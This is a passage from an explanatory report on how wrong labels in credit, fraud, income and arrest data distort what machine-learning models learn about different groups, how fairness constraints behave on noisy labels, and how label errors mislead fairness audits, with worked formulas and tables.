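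The data come in six versions, each with a million rows and 30 features. None of the rows describes a real applicant. Jesus and colleagues added random noise to a real bank's records to protect its customers, then used them to train a generative model, a program that learns the patterns in a table and produces new rows with similar ones. The sensitive attribute is age, which they divide at 50.

In the basic version, 1.8% of applications from the older group are fraudulent, compared with 0.9% from the younger. Jesus and colleagues suggest that fraudsters prefer to impersonate older people because banks give them higher credit limits. If so, the age recorded on a fraudulent application is that of the stolen identity, not the thief. The higher fraud rate would then reflect which people thieves choose to impersonate, and older people would be harmed both by the impersonation and by models that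 wrongly flag them. Among the most accurate models that Jesus and colleagues trained on this version, honest older applicants were more than three times as likely as honest younger ones to be flagged as fraudsters.

Another version, Variant II, has two age groups of equal size with a larger difference in fraud rates, 1.9% for the older group and 0.4% for the younger. About 1.15% of its rows are fraud. Later studies of label noise, including *Fair-OBNC* and *GFLC* (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025), have used this version.

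Jesus and colleagues say that every label comes from an application with a known outcome. The data leave out the few people the bank had already rejected, mainly for legal reasons or because they were under 18 or lived abroad. Having so few rejections reduces the selective labels problem, but the bank may still have missed some fraud, because a thief who empties a credit line can look a lot like a customer who ran out of money.

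No one can check the labels one by one either, because a synthetic row has no real applicant and so no true outcome to compare with its label. If the bank's own labels contained a pattern of errors, the generative model presumably learned that pattern too.

### One percent of a large number

Because fraud is rare, a small error rate among honest applications can make many of the fraud labels false. At the base rate in Variant II, 100,000 applications include 1,150 frauds and 98,850 honest applications. If the bank records every fraud correctly but also records 1% of the honest applications as fraud, it adds about 989 false labels. The table then has about 2,139 fraud labels, of which 46% are false.

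In the notation of the first section, with p for the base rate, the share of positive labels that are false is

ρ₀(1 − p) / [ρ₀(1 − p) + (1 − ρ₁)p].

The example has ρ₀ = 1%, ρ₁ = 0 and p = 1.15%. If the bank also missed 30% of the frauds, only 805 correct fraud labels would remain, and the false share would rise to 55%. The false share depends heavily on the base rate, as the table below shows for ρ₀ = 1% and ρ₁ = 0.

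| Share of true positives | True positives in 100,000 | False positive labels | Share of positive labels that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, a balanced table | 50,000 | 500 | 1% |
| 30%, as for bad loans in German Credit | 30,000 | 700 | 2% |
| 1.9%, older group in Variant II | 1,900 | 981 | 34% |
| 1.15%, all of Variant II | 1,150 | 989 | 46% |
| 0.4%, younger group in Variant II | 400 | 996 | 71% |

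The noise rate is the same in both age groups, but a fraud label is about twice as likely to be false for a younger applicant. The true fraud rate is almost five times as high in the older group as in the younger, but the errors reduce the recorded ratio to about two (2.9% versus 1.4%).

Errors in the other direction do far less damage to the honest labels. If the bank recorded 1% of the frauds as honest, about 12 of the nearly 99,000 honest labels would be false. The remaining fraud labels would all still be correct.

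It is not known whether 1% is realistic for any bank. If the rate were 0.1%, about 8% of the fraud labels would be false. Experiments often use much higher rates, however. Sulaiman and Roy shuffled the age column of Variant II, so that age had no connection with fraud, and then flipped both fraud and non-fraud labels in the older group at rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. At a base rate of 1.15%, flipping 5% of the labels makes about 82% of that group's fraud labels false, and flipping 20% makes about 96% false. Such experiments test how a method performs when most fraud labels are false, and it may perform differently at a bank with a well-run fraud team.

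### When a blocked application counts as fraud

Recording a decision as the outcome could produce error rates this high in real data. According to *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022), companies commonly label blocked applications as fraud in their next training set, although nobody learns whether they were fraudulent.

Banks often allow their models to flag up to 5% of honest applicants. If 1 application in 100 is fraudulent, a model at that limit blocks about 5 honest applicants for every fraudster who applies. If all those honest applicants are recorded as fraud in the next table, about 83% of the new fraud labels will be false, even if the bank discovers every fraud the model missed.

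Pombal and colleagues tested the effect on more than 500,000 real applications to a large bank. They trained a model, added the applications it blocked to the data as frauds, moved forward a month and trained again, for four rounds. In each round, they chose a cut-off that flagged 5% of the applicants recorded as honest. Measured with the real labels, the false positive rate for older applicants rose from 8% in the first round to 30% in the last, and the gap between the age groups widened.

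Pombal and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each age group to equalize the groups' recorded false positive rates, but this didn't reliably solve the problem, and the gap between their real rates still tended to grow. They also tried dropping the oldest training data, which brought the recorded false positive rate closer to the real one but widened the difference between the groups.

The researchers could see this because they had the real outcomes for applications that their models blocked in the simulation. A bank that had actually blocked those applications would have only the recorded labels and would believe it was flagging 5%.

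### Adult and the $50,000 line

The Adult table has 48,842 rows, each describing a person surveyed by the US government in March 1994. The label is positive if the person's income was above $50,000. Researchers have often used this label as a stand-in for creditworthiness. Lenders don't use the table, and the prediction has no obvious use, but it has been a standard test for so long that *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) still includes it, along with newer data, while acknowledging its problems.

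Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, looked for the source of the Adult table. Its documentation mentioned only a "1994 Census database", but the documentation of a closely related table pointed them to the 1994 annual supplement to the Current Population Survey, which the Census Bureau uses to measure employment. They found exact matches in the supplement for 13 of Adult's 15 columns. The match also gave them each person's income in dollars, which Adult had reduced to a yes or no.

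The choice of $50,000 mattered a great deal. The median income was $26,000 at the time, and about 24% of people earned more than $50,000, compared with about 12% of Black people and 11% of women. A model can therefore be right about most people in these two groups by always predicting a low income. An ordinary model was 85% accurate overall, but 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% for women. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the model served these groups especially well.

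Ding and colleagues then raised the income threshold in steps from $6,000 to $70,000 and repeated the usual fairness experiments. The gaps in demographic parity and equal opportunity changed substantially. Satisfying either measure reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. A fairness method may therefore appear to lose little accuracy on Adult because of the threshold chosen in the 1990s.

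An income label depends on the chosen threshold, much as a borrower's label depends on the rule for default. A person with an income of $40,000 is correctly labeled 0 if the threshold is higher than that and 1 if it is lower.

### What people told the interviewer

The labels can be false because they rely on what people told an interviewer. One person usually answers for the whole household, so nearly half of the answers in this survey are about somebody else (Bollinger, Hokayem and Ziliak, 2025, *The Good, The Bad and The Ugly*). Some people refuse to give their earnings. In the 1980s, 12% to 15% of the answers about earnings were missing, and the share rose during the 1990s. The Census Bureau fills these gaps with estimates, so some of Adult's labels are probably statistical guesses.

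Income is the only one of the three domains where researchers have checked many of the answers against an independent record. Bollinger and colleagues matched survey responses from 1996 to 2019 with the earnings that employers and self-employed people had reported to the government. Even among people who answered in two consecutive years, only 9% to 15% gave a figure within about 1% of the record.

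If the government records are correct, low earners tend to overstate their earnings and high earners tend to understate them, which would mean that Adult misses some people above $50,000. But the records also contain errors, mostly because they omit cash paid off the books. Once Bollinger and colleagues allowed for this, the pattern disappeared and the remaining errors looked random. Their estimates suggest that only about 60% of the records were right, so the records are a poor benchmark for the survey answers.

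Misreported income produces a wrong label only if the reported and true amounts fall on opposite sides of $50,000. Someone who earned $20,000 and reported $24,000 still gets a correct 0, while someone who earned $51,000 and reported $49,000 gets a 0 that should be a 1. Most wrong labels should therefore belong to people who earned close to $50,000. But *Earnings Through the Stages*, a Census Bureau study, found that some households reported no wages when their tax records showed some. A high earner who did this would get a 0 no matter how far above $50,000 they were.

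The errors also appear to differ between men and women. In the simplest comparison by Bollinger and colleagues, women's answers were usually closer to the records than men's. *Manning up and womaning down* (2018), another Census Bureau study, found that when a wife earned more than her husband, people tended to overstate his earnings and understate hers. Another version of the paper compared couples in which the wife earned slightly more than her husband with couples in which she earned slightly less, and found that the first group were 15.9 percentage points more likely to under-report her earnings relative to his.

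For a couple whose incomes are near $50,000, this could turn the wife's correct 1 into a 0 and her husband's correct 0 into a 1. Such errors would exaggerate the difference between men and women in the column that researchers use to study it. The effect on the whole table may be small, though, because only couples near $50,000 in which the wife earned more are affected.

The evidence about race is less direct. Meyer, Mittag and Wu (2024), in *Race, Ethnicity, and Measurement Error*, reviewed studies that compared surveys with official records and found larger errors for Black and Hispanic people than for white people. Most of the errors came from people not reporting benefits, such as food stamps, or other payments, such as pensions. Someone who receives food stamps is unlikely to have an income near $50,000, so these errors probably change few of Adult's labels.

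These studies all measure errors in dollars or in reports of benefits, not the share of people whose reported income falls on the wrong side of $50,000. The records that Bollinger and colleagues used also start two years after the survey that Adult is drawn from.

### Does newer census data have better labels?

Ding and colleagues proposed replacing Adult with tables from the American Community Survey, a much larger survey that the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. The law requires people to take part. The new income table for 2018 has 1,664,500 rows, and there are versions for each state and each year from 2014 to 2018. Researchers can choose a different income threshold or predict something else, such as whether a person has a job or public health insurance.

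There is a strong case for switching from Adult to the new tables. Results from the new tables varied so much between states that a fairness claim based on a single table from 1994 deserves little trust. The documentation is also far better. But the standard version keeps the threshold at $50,000 so that researchers can compare it with Adult, and the label still depends on what people reported about their income. Better sampling doesn't correct misreported incomes, and Guha and colleagues, who used the Californian part of the 2018 data, had no verified labels for it either.

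Without verified labels, Guha and colleagues could only compare how often software flagged possible errors in each group. They ran Cleanlab on Adult, the Californian data, the two credit tables and a table of heart patients. In most comparisons, it flagged a larger share of the privileged group, such as men or white people. Guha and colleagues suspect that the software is better at finding the kinds of errors that affect the majority, and so misses more errors in other groups, although the privileged group's labels may really be worse.

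The $50,000 cutoff between Adult's two income labels could also lead Cleanlab to flag more men than women, even if the interviewers had recorded every income correctly. Cleanlab looks for labels that disagree with a model's predictions. A model that predicts a low income for nearly every woman will usually match the women's labels. More men earn close to the cutoff, where the model is often wrong.

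## How wrong labels change what a model learns about each group

Nobody knows what share of the labels in the credit, fraud and income tables is wrong. But if we assume noise rates for each group, we can derive what a model will learn from the labels. For now, default is the positive class, so ρ₀ is the share of repayers the bank's file lists as defaulters, and ρ₁ is the share of defaulters it lists as repayers.

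### True risk and learned risk

If 100 borrowers in group B have identical features and 40 of them default, each has a true risk of 40%. If the bank's file lists all 40 correctly but also lists 12 of the 60 repayers (20%) as defaulters, it shows 52 defaults. A model trained on many such borrowers will fit these labels correctly and so predict a risk of 52%, which is 12 percentage points too high.

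Now let η be the true risk for any set of features. The file shows a default if the borrower defaulted and the record is right, which has probability (1 − ρ₁)η, or if the borrower repaid and the record is wrong, which has probability ρ₀(1 − η). With enough data, a flexible model learns the sum:

learned risk = (1 − ρ₁)η + ρ₀(1 − η) = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)η.

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues) uses this relationship for noise rates that depend only on the true outcome. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves that it also holds when the rates vary with a person's features, so each group can have its own rates. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives the same formula for the probabilities a neural network outputs once training has converged.

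Label errors narrow the range of risks that a model learns. If 20% of repaid loans are mislabeled as defaults (ρ₀ = 20%) and no defaults are mislabeled as repaid (ρ₁ = 0), the learned risk runs from 20% to 100%, so a borrower who is certain to repay still gets a 20% risk of default.

### Where the cut-off lands

Suppose the bank refuses everyone whose learned risk is above 50%. Solving the formula for η gives the true risk at which refusals begin, a result that Natarajan and colleagues also derive:

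(½ − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

| Errors in the file | Learned risk | Refusals begin at a true risk of |
|---|---|---|
| None | η | 50% |
| 20% of repayers and 20% of defaulters | 0.2 + 0.6η | 50% |
| 20% of repayers only | 0.2 + 0.8η | 37.5% |
| 20% of defaulters only | 0.8η | 62.5% |

Suppose a bank refuses applicants in both groups when their predicted risk of default is 50% or more. If group A's labels are correct but 20% of group B's repayers are wrongly labelled as defaulters, the bank will refuse members of B whose true risk is 37.5% or more. An applicant with a true risk of 40% would then be accepted in group A but refused in group B.

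Label errors shift this cut-off only when ρ₀ and ρ₁ differ. Symmetric noise, which flips both outcomes at the same rate τ, leaves it unchanged. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) shows that under symmetric noise the learned risk minus ½ equals (1 − 2τ)(η − ½). As long as τ is below one half, the learned risk and the true risk η fall on the same side of ½, so the bank makes the same decision as it would with correct labels. Menon and colleagues prove that this remains true when the rate differs from person to person. A bank could therefore have no errors in group A and 30% symmetric noise in group B and, given enough data, still refuse both groups from a true risk of 50%.

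But one half is the only cut-off that symmetric noise leaves unchanged, as Menon and colleagues also show, and a bank that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan will choose a lower one. Suppose it refuses anyone with a learned risk above 20%. With symmetric noise of 10%, a learned risk of 20% corresponds to a true risk of 12.5%. With 20% noise, the learned risk never falls below 20%, so the bank refuses everyone who has any chance of defaulting.

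Many companies rank applications instead of using a fixed cut-off, for example by reviewing the riskiest 5%. The learned risk always rises with the true risk, so noise with the same two rates for everyone leaves the ranking intact. Group-dependent noise preserves the order within each group but not between groups. Sulaiman and Roy's fraud experiments add noise only for older applicants. At a noise rate of 10%, an older applicant with a 1% true risk of fraud gets a learned risk of 10.8%, which ranks them above a younger applicant whose true risk is 10%.

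A bank that knew its noise rates could undo the shift. Natarajan and colleagues show that the right cut-off for the learned risk is (1 − ρ₁ + ρ₀)/2, which is 60% for group B in the example. They also get the same effect by weighting mistakes on the two labels differently during training. On artificial data, their methods were more than 88% accurate with 40% of the labels wrong. But a bank rarely knows its noise rates, and this solution requires a different cut-off for each group.

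The formula also describes an ideal model, whereas real models learn from limited data. Menon and colleagues give a bound showing that a model's excess error on symmetrically noisy labels can become as much as 1/(1 − 2τ) times as large on the true labels, where τ is the noise rate. The factor is about 1.7 at 20% noise and 5 at 40%. Simple models can do far worse. Menon and colleagues cite a result by Long and Servedio that, under symmetric noise, some standard training methods for linear models can produce models that perform close to random guessing, at least on data constructed to make them fail.

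### When the group is not a feature

The law often forbids a lender to use race or sex in its decisions (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019, *Noise-tolerant fair classification*). A model without the group column must give the same score to everyone with the same features, so errors in group B's labels also affect members of group A with similar features.

Suppose again that the file lists 20% of B's repayers as defaulters and has no errors for A, and that people with the same features have the same true risk η in both groups. If b is the share of B among people with certain features, the noise rate among repayers with those features is 0.2b, and the learned risk is 0.2b + (1 − 0.2b)η.

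| Share of B among people with the same features | Refusals begin at a true risk of |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 50% | 44.4% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 100% | 37.5% |

If the features reveal nothing about an applicant's group and the groups are equally large, the bank refuses everyone whose true risk is 44.4% or higher. Compared with a model that has the group column, this helps members of B whose true risk is between 37.5% and 44.4%. It hurts members of A whose true risk is between 44.4% and 50%, who lose loans because of errors in other people's records.

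Including postcodes can undo much of this protection. In a district where 90% of borrowers belong to B, refusals begin at 39%, close to the cut-off for a model that has the group column. The few members of A who live there face the same cut-off. The more the remaining columns reveal about who belongs to B, the less deleting the group column protects B.

### Extra features and arrest data

Giving a model every available feature can do harm when the label is a proxy, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Statisticians usually advise including every feature because a useless one should do no harm. The paper's main example of the problem is a model that predicts arrests as a stand-in for crime.

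Suppose police make an arrest for half of all offences in a heavily policed district and a quarter of those in a lightly policed one. Two people, one from each district, each have two past arrests. The person in the heavily policed district has probably committed about four offences, and the other about eight. If each person's number of offences then moves halfway towards an average of four, the first will commit about four more and the second about six, leading to about 2 arrests for the first and 1.5 for the second.

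A model that includes the district will give the first person the higher score, which is correct for arrests but wrong for offences. A model without the district will give both people the same score because their records are the same. This is less accurate for arrests but more accurate for offences.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Adding a feature changes the mean squared error on the true outcome by

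V − 2C.

V is the extra variation that the feature creates in the predictions for people who are otherwise alike. C is the covariance between the new predictions and the true outcome among those people, so it is positive if the feature moves predictions in the right direction. A new feature helps only if C is more than half of V. V can't be negative, so if C is zero or negative, any change the feature makes to the predictions makes them worse on average.

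The lender in the previous example fits this condition. Among people with the same other features, group membership is unrelated to true risk, so C is zero. Adding the group column only lets the model learn whose labels contain errors. If the labels differed from the truth only by independent random noise, the usual advice that more information helps would still generally hold.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests made in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. They trained two models to predict real rearrests. One used age and the number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody had recorded the true offences, so the researchers simulated them, with a probability that depended on age, past arrests and an effect of the district that they could adjust.

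They compared the models by AUC, which here is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who offends above a randomly chosen person who does not. The model without the district had the higher AUC when people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to offend than others with the same age and record. The model with the district had the higher AUC when they were sufficiently more likely to offend.

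So whether to drop the district column depends on a number that nobody can measure. The invented example gives one reason the number might be negative, but it could be positive if police concentrate on districts where people actually offend more. The theorem is sound either way, but a court can't use the experiment to make that choice.

Their second case has a better measure of the true outcome. American health systems have used predicted medical spending to choose patients for extra care, although sick Black patients tend to spend less than equally sick white patients. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained one model to predict spending from 150 features, and another from the 128 left after removing past spending and demographic data. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who later had at least three chronic diseases. The data were a synthetic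 version of real records, released by the original researchers to protect patients' privacy.

### Forcing equal error rates on wrong labels

A lender may try to repair an unfair model by adding a constraint during training, such as equal true positive rates. The software then searches for the most accurate rule that satisfies the constraint, but it calculates both accuracy and fairness from the recorded labels. Wang and colleagues show how this can hurt a group whose labels are all correct.

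One of the paper's numerical examples can be restated as a loan problem, with repayment now the positive class. There are four kinds of applicant, and the model can tell which kind an applicant is but not which group they belong to. Group A's labels are all correct, but a quarter of group B's are wrong, with some repayments recorded as defaults and some defaults as repayments.

| Kind of applicant | Group A | Group B, true outcome | Group B, in the file |
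|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 default | 300 default | 75 repaid, 225 defaulted |
| 2 | 100 default | 100 repay | 75 repaid, 25 defaulted |
| 3 | 100 repay | 100 repay | 75 repaid, 25 defaulted |
| 4 | 100 repay | 100 repay | 75 repaid, 25 defaulted |

These are the results of three possible rules, with group A's figure before group B's in each cell.

| The lender approves | True positive rate in the file | Real true positive rate | Correct decisions |
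|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds 3 and 4 | 100%, 50% | 100%, 67% | 100%, 83% |
| Kinds 2 and 4 | 50%, 50% | 50%, 67% | 50%, 83% |
| Kinds 2, 3 and 4 | 100%, 75% | 100%, 100% | 75%, 100% |

Without a constraint, the lender would approve kinds 3 and 4, which produces the fewest errors in the file. If it must equalize true positive rates in the file, it approves kinds 2 and 4 instead. Half of A's repayers lose their loans, and B gains nothing, because the lender has swapped 100 of B's repayers for another 100. The real gap in true positive rates shrinks from 33 points in A's favor to 17 in B's, but only because A's rate has fallen.

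Approving kinds 2, 3 and 4 would give a loan to every repayer in both groups. With correct labels, the lender would choose this rule under the constraint. With the wrong labels, the rule appears to violate the constraint because 75 of B's defaulters of kind 1 are listed as repayers. The lender is right to refuse them, but each refusal counts as a missed repayer, so B's true positive rate appears to be 75%.

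Wang and colleagues also have a more general result for two groups that are identical except that one has symmetric label noise, and a model that treats both alike. The recorded repayers in the noisy group include some real defaulters, so that group's recorded true positive rate lies between the lender's approval rates for repayers and defaulters. It can match the clean group's rate only if the lender approves defaulters as often as repayers, which would make the model useless. Real groups are never identical, and real software allows a small gap between their rates, so a model is unlikely to become completely useless in practice.

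Their other numerical example is weaker. The rule they present as the best fair one makes 250 errors in the file, but approving everybody would also satisfy the fairness constraint and make only 110. A lender with no constraint would approve everybody too, so the wrong labels, not the attempt at fairness, cause the harm to the clean group in that example.

### The experiment on Adult

To test whether this happens with real data, Wang and colleagues flipped 30% of the women's labels in the Adult income dataset, in both directions, and left the men's unchanged. They then trained one model without constraints and another constrained to have equal true positive rates for women and men. The positive class must be an income of $50,000 or less, because the published rates and accuracies are consistent only if about 89% of the women and 69% of the men are positive.

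| | Women, no constraint → constraint | Men, no constraint → constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Low earners classified correctly | 97.1% → 96.4% | 92.4% → 98.3% |
| High earners classified correctly | 46.7% → 21.9% | 53.2% → 15.7% |
| Accuracy | 91.6% → 88.3% | 80.4% → 73.0% |

The constraint made the true positive rates nearly equal by classifying almost everyone as a low earner. A lender that used the model's income predictions to judge creditworthiness would turn away about 84% of high-earning men, up from 47% without the constraint. Accuracy fell more for men than for women, even though none of the men's labels were wrong. For women, the constrained model was slightly less accurate than predicting a low income for all of them.

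This comparison doesn't show how much of the harm the label errors caused, because a fairness constraint can reduce accuracy even with perfect labels. Another of their experiments is more informative because it compares models that all have an equalized odds constraint, some trained on correct labels and others on labels with errors among the women.

| Women's labels flipped | Accuracy | Largest gap between the sexes |
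|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.8% | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 83.2% | 3.9 points |
| 20% | 82.1% | 3.8 points |
| 30% | 81.4% | 7.2 points |
| 40% | 79.6% | 5.1 points |

By this comparison, 30% noise lowers accuracy by about 2.4 points, much less than the drop for men in the first experiment. Fairness worsens at lower noise levels than accuracy does. With 10% of the women's labels wrong, accuracy is almost unchanged but the gap is about eight times as large, so someone who monitored only accuracy would probably not notice the change.

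### Can the constraint correct for the noise?

Wang and colleagues propose two methods that use estimated noise rates for each group to adjust both the training objective and the fairness constraint. They tested the methods on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and data on law students, after flipping labels at rates between 10% and 55%. On Adult, an ordinary fair model trained on the noisy labels had a gap of 8.4 points and 76.1% accuracy. The better of the two methods cut the gap to 1.2 points and raised accuracy to 77.0%.

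On German Credit, one method reduced the gap to zero, with 70.0% accuracy. But 70% of the loans in that table are good, so a model that approved everyone would also have had no gap and about the same accuracy. The other method widened the gap from 2.7 points to 11.8.

Wang and colleagues also make a mathematical mistake when they convert recorded error rates into true ones. They assume that a prediction is independent of the true outcome once the recorded outcome is known. Their own description of the noise implies the reverse. Labels flip at random among people with the same group and true outcome, so the prediction is independent of the recorded outcome once the group and true outcome are known. In the loan example, their formula gives 42% for group B's true positive rate under the constrained rule, measured against true outcomes, but the correct figure is 67%.

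The loan example doesn't depend on this formula, so the warning still holds. But the exact figures the formula gives for the unfairness remaining under a constraint aren't reliable. The adjusted constraints also use the formula, so their good results on some datasets are evidence only for those datasets.

Fairness constraints can also reduce the error caused by biased labels, even when only one group's labels are biased, according to work by Blum and Stangl that Wang and colleagues cite. If prejudice has pushed a group's recorded repayment rate below its real one, forcing the rates together may move the model closer to the truth. A lender would need to know roughly how its labels are wrong to predict whether a constraint will help or do harm. Constraints can do harm even when the labels are correct. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) argues that popular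 fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for marginalised groups and can even leave all groups worse off.

### Fault Lines: random noise

The largest experiment on these questions is *Fault Lines*, a benchmark by Jackson and colleagues. It covers 15 tables of about 2,000 to 4 million rows, on subjects such as income, unemployment, credit and health. They trained 22 kinds of model, from simple linear ones to neural networks, and compared the effects of random noise and noise in one subgroup.

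For random noise, 5% to 50% of all labels were flipped. These results are averages for five of the models, without noise and with 30% to 40% noise.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (many small decision trees) | 85.1% → 83.6% | 84.0% → 78.8% |
| Robust-GBDT (trees designed to tolerate noise) | 85.4% → 84.3% | 83.0% → 79.0% |
| FT Transformer (neural network) | 85.1% → 84.0% | 82.4% → 81.0% |
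| ResNet (neural network) | 83.8% → 82.0% | 81.0% → 76.9% |
| SVM (linear model) | 83.4% → 78.1% | 78.3% → 71.8% |

The FT Transformer's averages leave out two tables that had too many columns for it.

Jackson and colleagues report that the best models suffered "no significant degradation" with up to 40% random noise. This is true of accuracy, which their statistical test appears to have used, but CatBoost's AUC fell by more than five points, a substantial loss for a bank that ranks applicants.

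The test was also not very sensitive, because it pooled results from 15 very different tables, and the differences between them could easily hide a real drop. Even an average difference of nearly six points was not significant. Comparing each table only with itself would have been a better way to detect a loss.

The formula helps explain why accuracy held up better than AUC. Symmetric noise does not move the 50% cut-off, so most yes-or-no predictions stay the same. In theory it also preserves the ranking, but at 40% noise it shrinks every difference in risk to a fifth of its real size. Two applicants with true risks of 10% and 20% would have learned risks of 42% and 44%, and a model trained on limited data will often rank them in the wrong order.

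Random noise could also widen or narrow the gaps between groups. With 30% noise, the gap in false negative rates grew modestly in hypertension data, while the racial gap in hospital readmissions data shrank slightly. For an SVM trained on data about American colleges, the equalized odds gap between veterans and others nearly doubled, from 6.5 points to 12.4. Jackson and colleagues suggest this happens because base rates differ between groups, and even random errors can overwhelm the true positives in a group that has few of them.

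### Fault Lines: noise in one subgroup

The other main experiment by Jackson and colleagues had 30% noise in a single subgroup of each table, or about 7% overall by their estimate. Fairness got worse for all the models. The gap in equal opportunity grew by about 22 points on average, while the gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds grew by up to 14 and 35 points. Predictive parity shifted by about 10 points for some models and hardly at all for others.

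Changes in performance were a poor guide to changes in fairness. ResNet's AUC fell by an average of 4.4%. In the tables on income and public health coverage, it barely changed, but fairness became much worse. In a table on deaths in intensive care, AUC dropped sharply while fairness stayed fairly stable.

The formula may explain the income table. The subgroup was racial and made up 29% of the rows, and the flips mostly relabeled high earners as low earners. If 30% of the high earners in the subgroup have the wrong label, the learned probability of a high income for its members is 0.7 times the true one. A model that has race as a feature, or can infer it from others, will then predict a high income for them only if their true probability is above 71%, compared with 50% for everyone else. The ranking within each group stays the same, and in about half of all pairs of people, both are outside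 the subgroup, so the AUC can change little even when many people in the subgroup lose a positive prediction.

The unemployment table is a more extreme case. When Jackson and colleagues added the noise, accuracy stayed at about 97% for all the models, but the equal opportunity gap for logistic regression, a simple linear model, rose from about 16 points to 79. Fewer than 4% of the people in the table are unemployed, so a model that predicted work for everyone would be more than 96% accurate. It would also have no equal opportunity gap, because it would miss all the unemployed people in every group. This may be why some of the neural networks appeared perfectly fair before the noise.

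Models designed for fairness didn't solve the problem, even though Jackson and colleagues assumed that the models' users knew which feature the noise depended on. The steadiest of these models, FairEG, lost between 0.8% and 3.6% of its AUC, but its AUC started almost 24% below CatBoost's. Another, FairRS, saw its equalized odds gap grow by more than 300%. Among ordinary models, the FT Transformer lost a third less AUC than XGBoost, which is tree-based like CatBoost, but the FT Transformer's results varied much more with its settings.

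Label errors sometimes did more harm to a group that had fewer of them. In the hospital readmission data, Jackson and colleagues also tried noise that increased with a patient's age. The equalized odds gap was larger for patients aged 30 to 40, although they had fewer wrong labels than older patients. The researchers attribute this to the extra positive labels among older patients, which distorted false positive rates.

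### How far the benchmark can be trusted

Jackson and colleagues conclude that models can tolerate up to 40% random noise but not 5% to 10% biased noise. The experiments don't fully support blaming bias for this difference, because the two kinds of noise also differed in direction. The random noise flipped both outcomes at the same rate, while the biased noise mostly flipped one outcome into the other. One-way errors shift a 50% cut-off even when they are equally common in every group. Separating the effect of targeting a group from the effect of the errors' direction would require two more tests, one with one-way noise spread over the whole table and one with symmetric noise confined to the subgroup.

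The 7% figure is also uncertain. It is the subgroup's share of the table multiplied by 30%, which assumes that 30% of everyone in the subgroup had their label flipped. But in the hypertension table, Jackson and colleagues changed only the labels of poor people who had hypertension. If they flipped 30% of those, the overall error rate was lower than the 7.5% that this calculation gives, and the damage would be more striking because fewer wrong labels caused it.

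All the label noise was artificial. Jackson and colleagues treated the original labels as correct, although the income data were self-reported in a survey, and they chose the 30% rate because it was high enough to produce a clear effect. No study has shown that a real bank or government agency makes errors at that rate in one group and none in the others.

The benchmark also contains no fraud or recidivism data, although its introduction mentions criminal justice. Its one credit table has 2,220 rows and defines its subgroup by delinquency status rather than by race, sex or age. The results for income by race are the most relevant, and they come from large tables, so chance is unlikely to explain them. For loans and rearrests, the case that wrong labels harm one group more than another still depends mainly on the formula and on smaller experiments such as those by Wang and colleagues.

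## How wrong labels mislead a fairness audit

Labels can also be wrong in the data used to test a model. Suppose a bank has a sound model, and an auditor wants to know whether it treats two groups equally. The auditor runs the model on past cases that weren't in its training data and compares its predictions with the recorded outcomes. If some of those outcomes are wrong, some correct predictions will count as mistakes and some mistakes as correct. The auditor may then find a gap between the groups that doesn't exist, or miss a real one. Studies of label cleaning have the same weakness when they score their models on uncleaned test labels.

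### A false gap

Default is the positive class, so a positive prediction means the model would refuse the loan. The auditor has files on 1,000 past borrowers from group A and 1,000 from group B. In each group, 400 people defaulted, a base rate of 40%. The model's error rates are also the same in both groups. It would refuse 280 of the 400 defaulters (a true positive rate of 70%) and 120 of the 600 repayers (a false positive rate of 20%).

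Group A's labels are correct, but the file lists 20% of B's repayers, or 120 people, as defaulters. The model would refuse 24 of them, the same 20% as for other repayers. The auditor sees 520 defaulters in B, of whom the model refuses 304 (280 real defaulters and 24 mislabelled repayers), or about 58%, compared with 70% of the defaulters in A. The audit reports a gap of about 12 points in equal opportunity, caused entirely by the wrong labels.

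With p for the base rate, the general formula is

measured TPR = [(1 − ρ₁)p × TPR + ρ₀(1 − p) × FPR] / [(1 − ρ₁)p + ρ₀(1 − p)].

A group's measured true positive rate is the share of its recorded positives that the model flags. Some recorded positives may be mislabeled, so this rate is a weighted average of the real true positive rate and the real false positive rate. The larger the mislabeled share, the closer the measured rate gets to the real false positive rate. The measured false positive rate is a similar average over the recorded negatives.

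These are the results for group B with errors in different directions.

| Errors in B's labels | Measured base rate | Measured true positive rate | Measured false positive rate | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 70% | 20% | 70% |
| 20% of repayers listed as defaulters | 52% | 58% | 20% | 76% |
| 20% of defaulters listed as repayers | 32% | 70% | 26% | 56% |
| Both | 44% | 56% | 27% | 62% |

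Label errors in one direction leave one of the two rates unchanged, but precision changes in every case. The share of people refused, which demographic parity compares across groups, stays at 40% because it doesn't depend on the labels.

A false gap can do harm if the bank tries to close it. In the audit, the model appears too lenient with defaulters in B, so the bank might lower its cut-off for that group. Suppose it then refuses another 40 defaulters and another 100 repayers, 20 of whom the file lists as defaulters. The measured true positive rate in B rises to 364 out of 520, or 70%, and the gap disappears from the audit. But the bank now refuses 37% of B's actual repayers, compared with 20% of A's.

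Label errors can mislead an audit even when their rates are the same in both groups, if the groups' base rates differ. In Variant II of the Bank Account Fraud data, 1.9% of applications from the older group and 0.4% of those from the younger group are fraudulent. Suppose that in both groups a model flags 70% of the frauds and 5% of the honest applications, and the bank records 1% of honest applications as fraud. The model will appear to catch 48% of the fraud in the older group and 24% in the younger, because most of the younger group's fraud labels are false.

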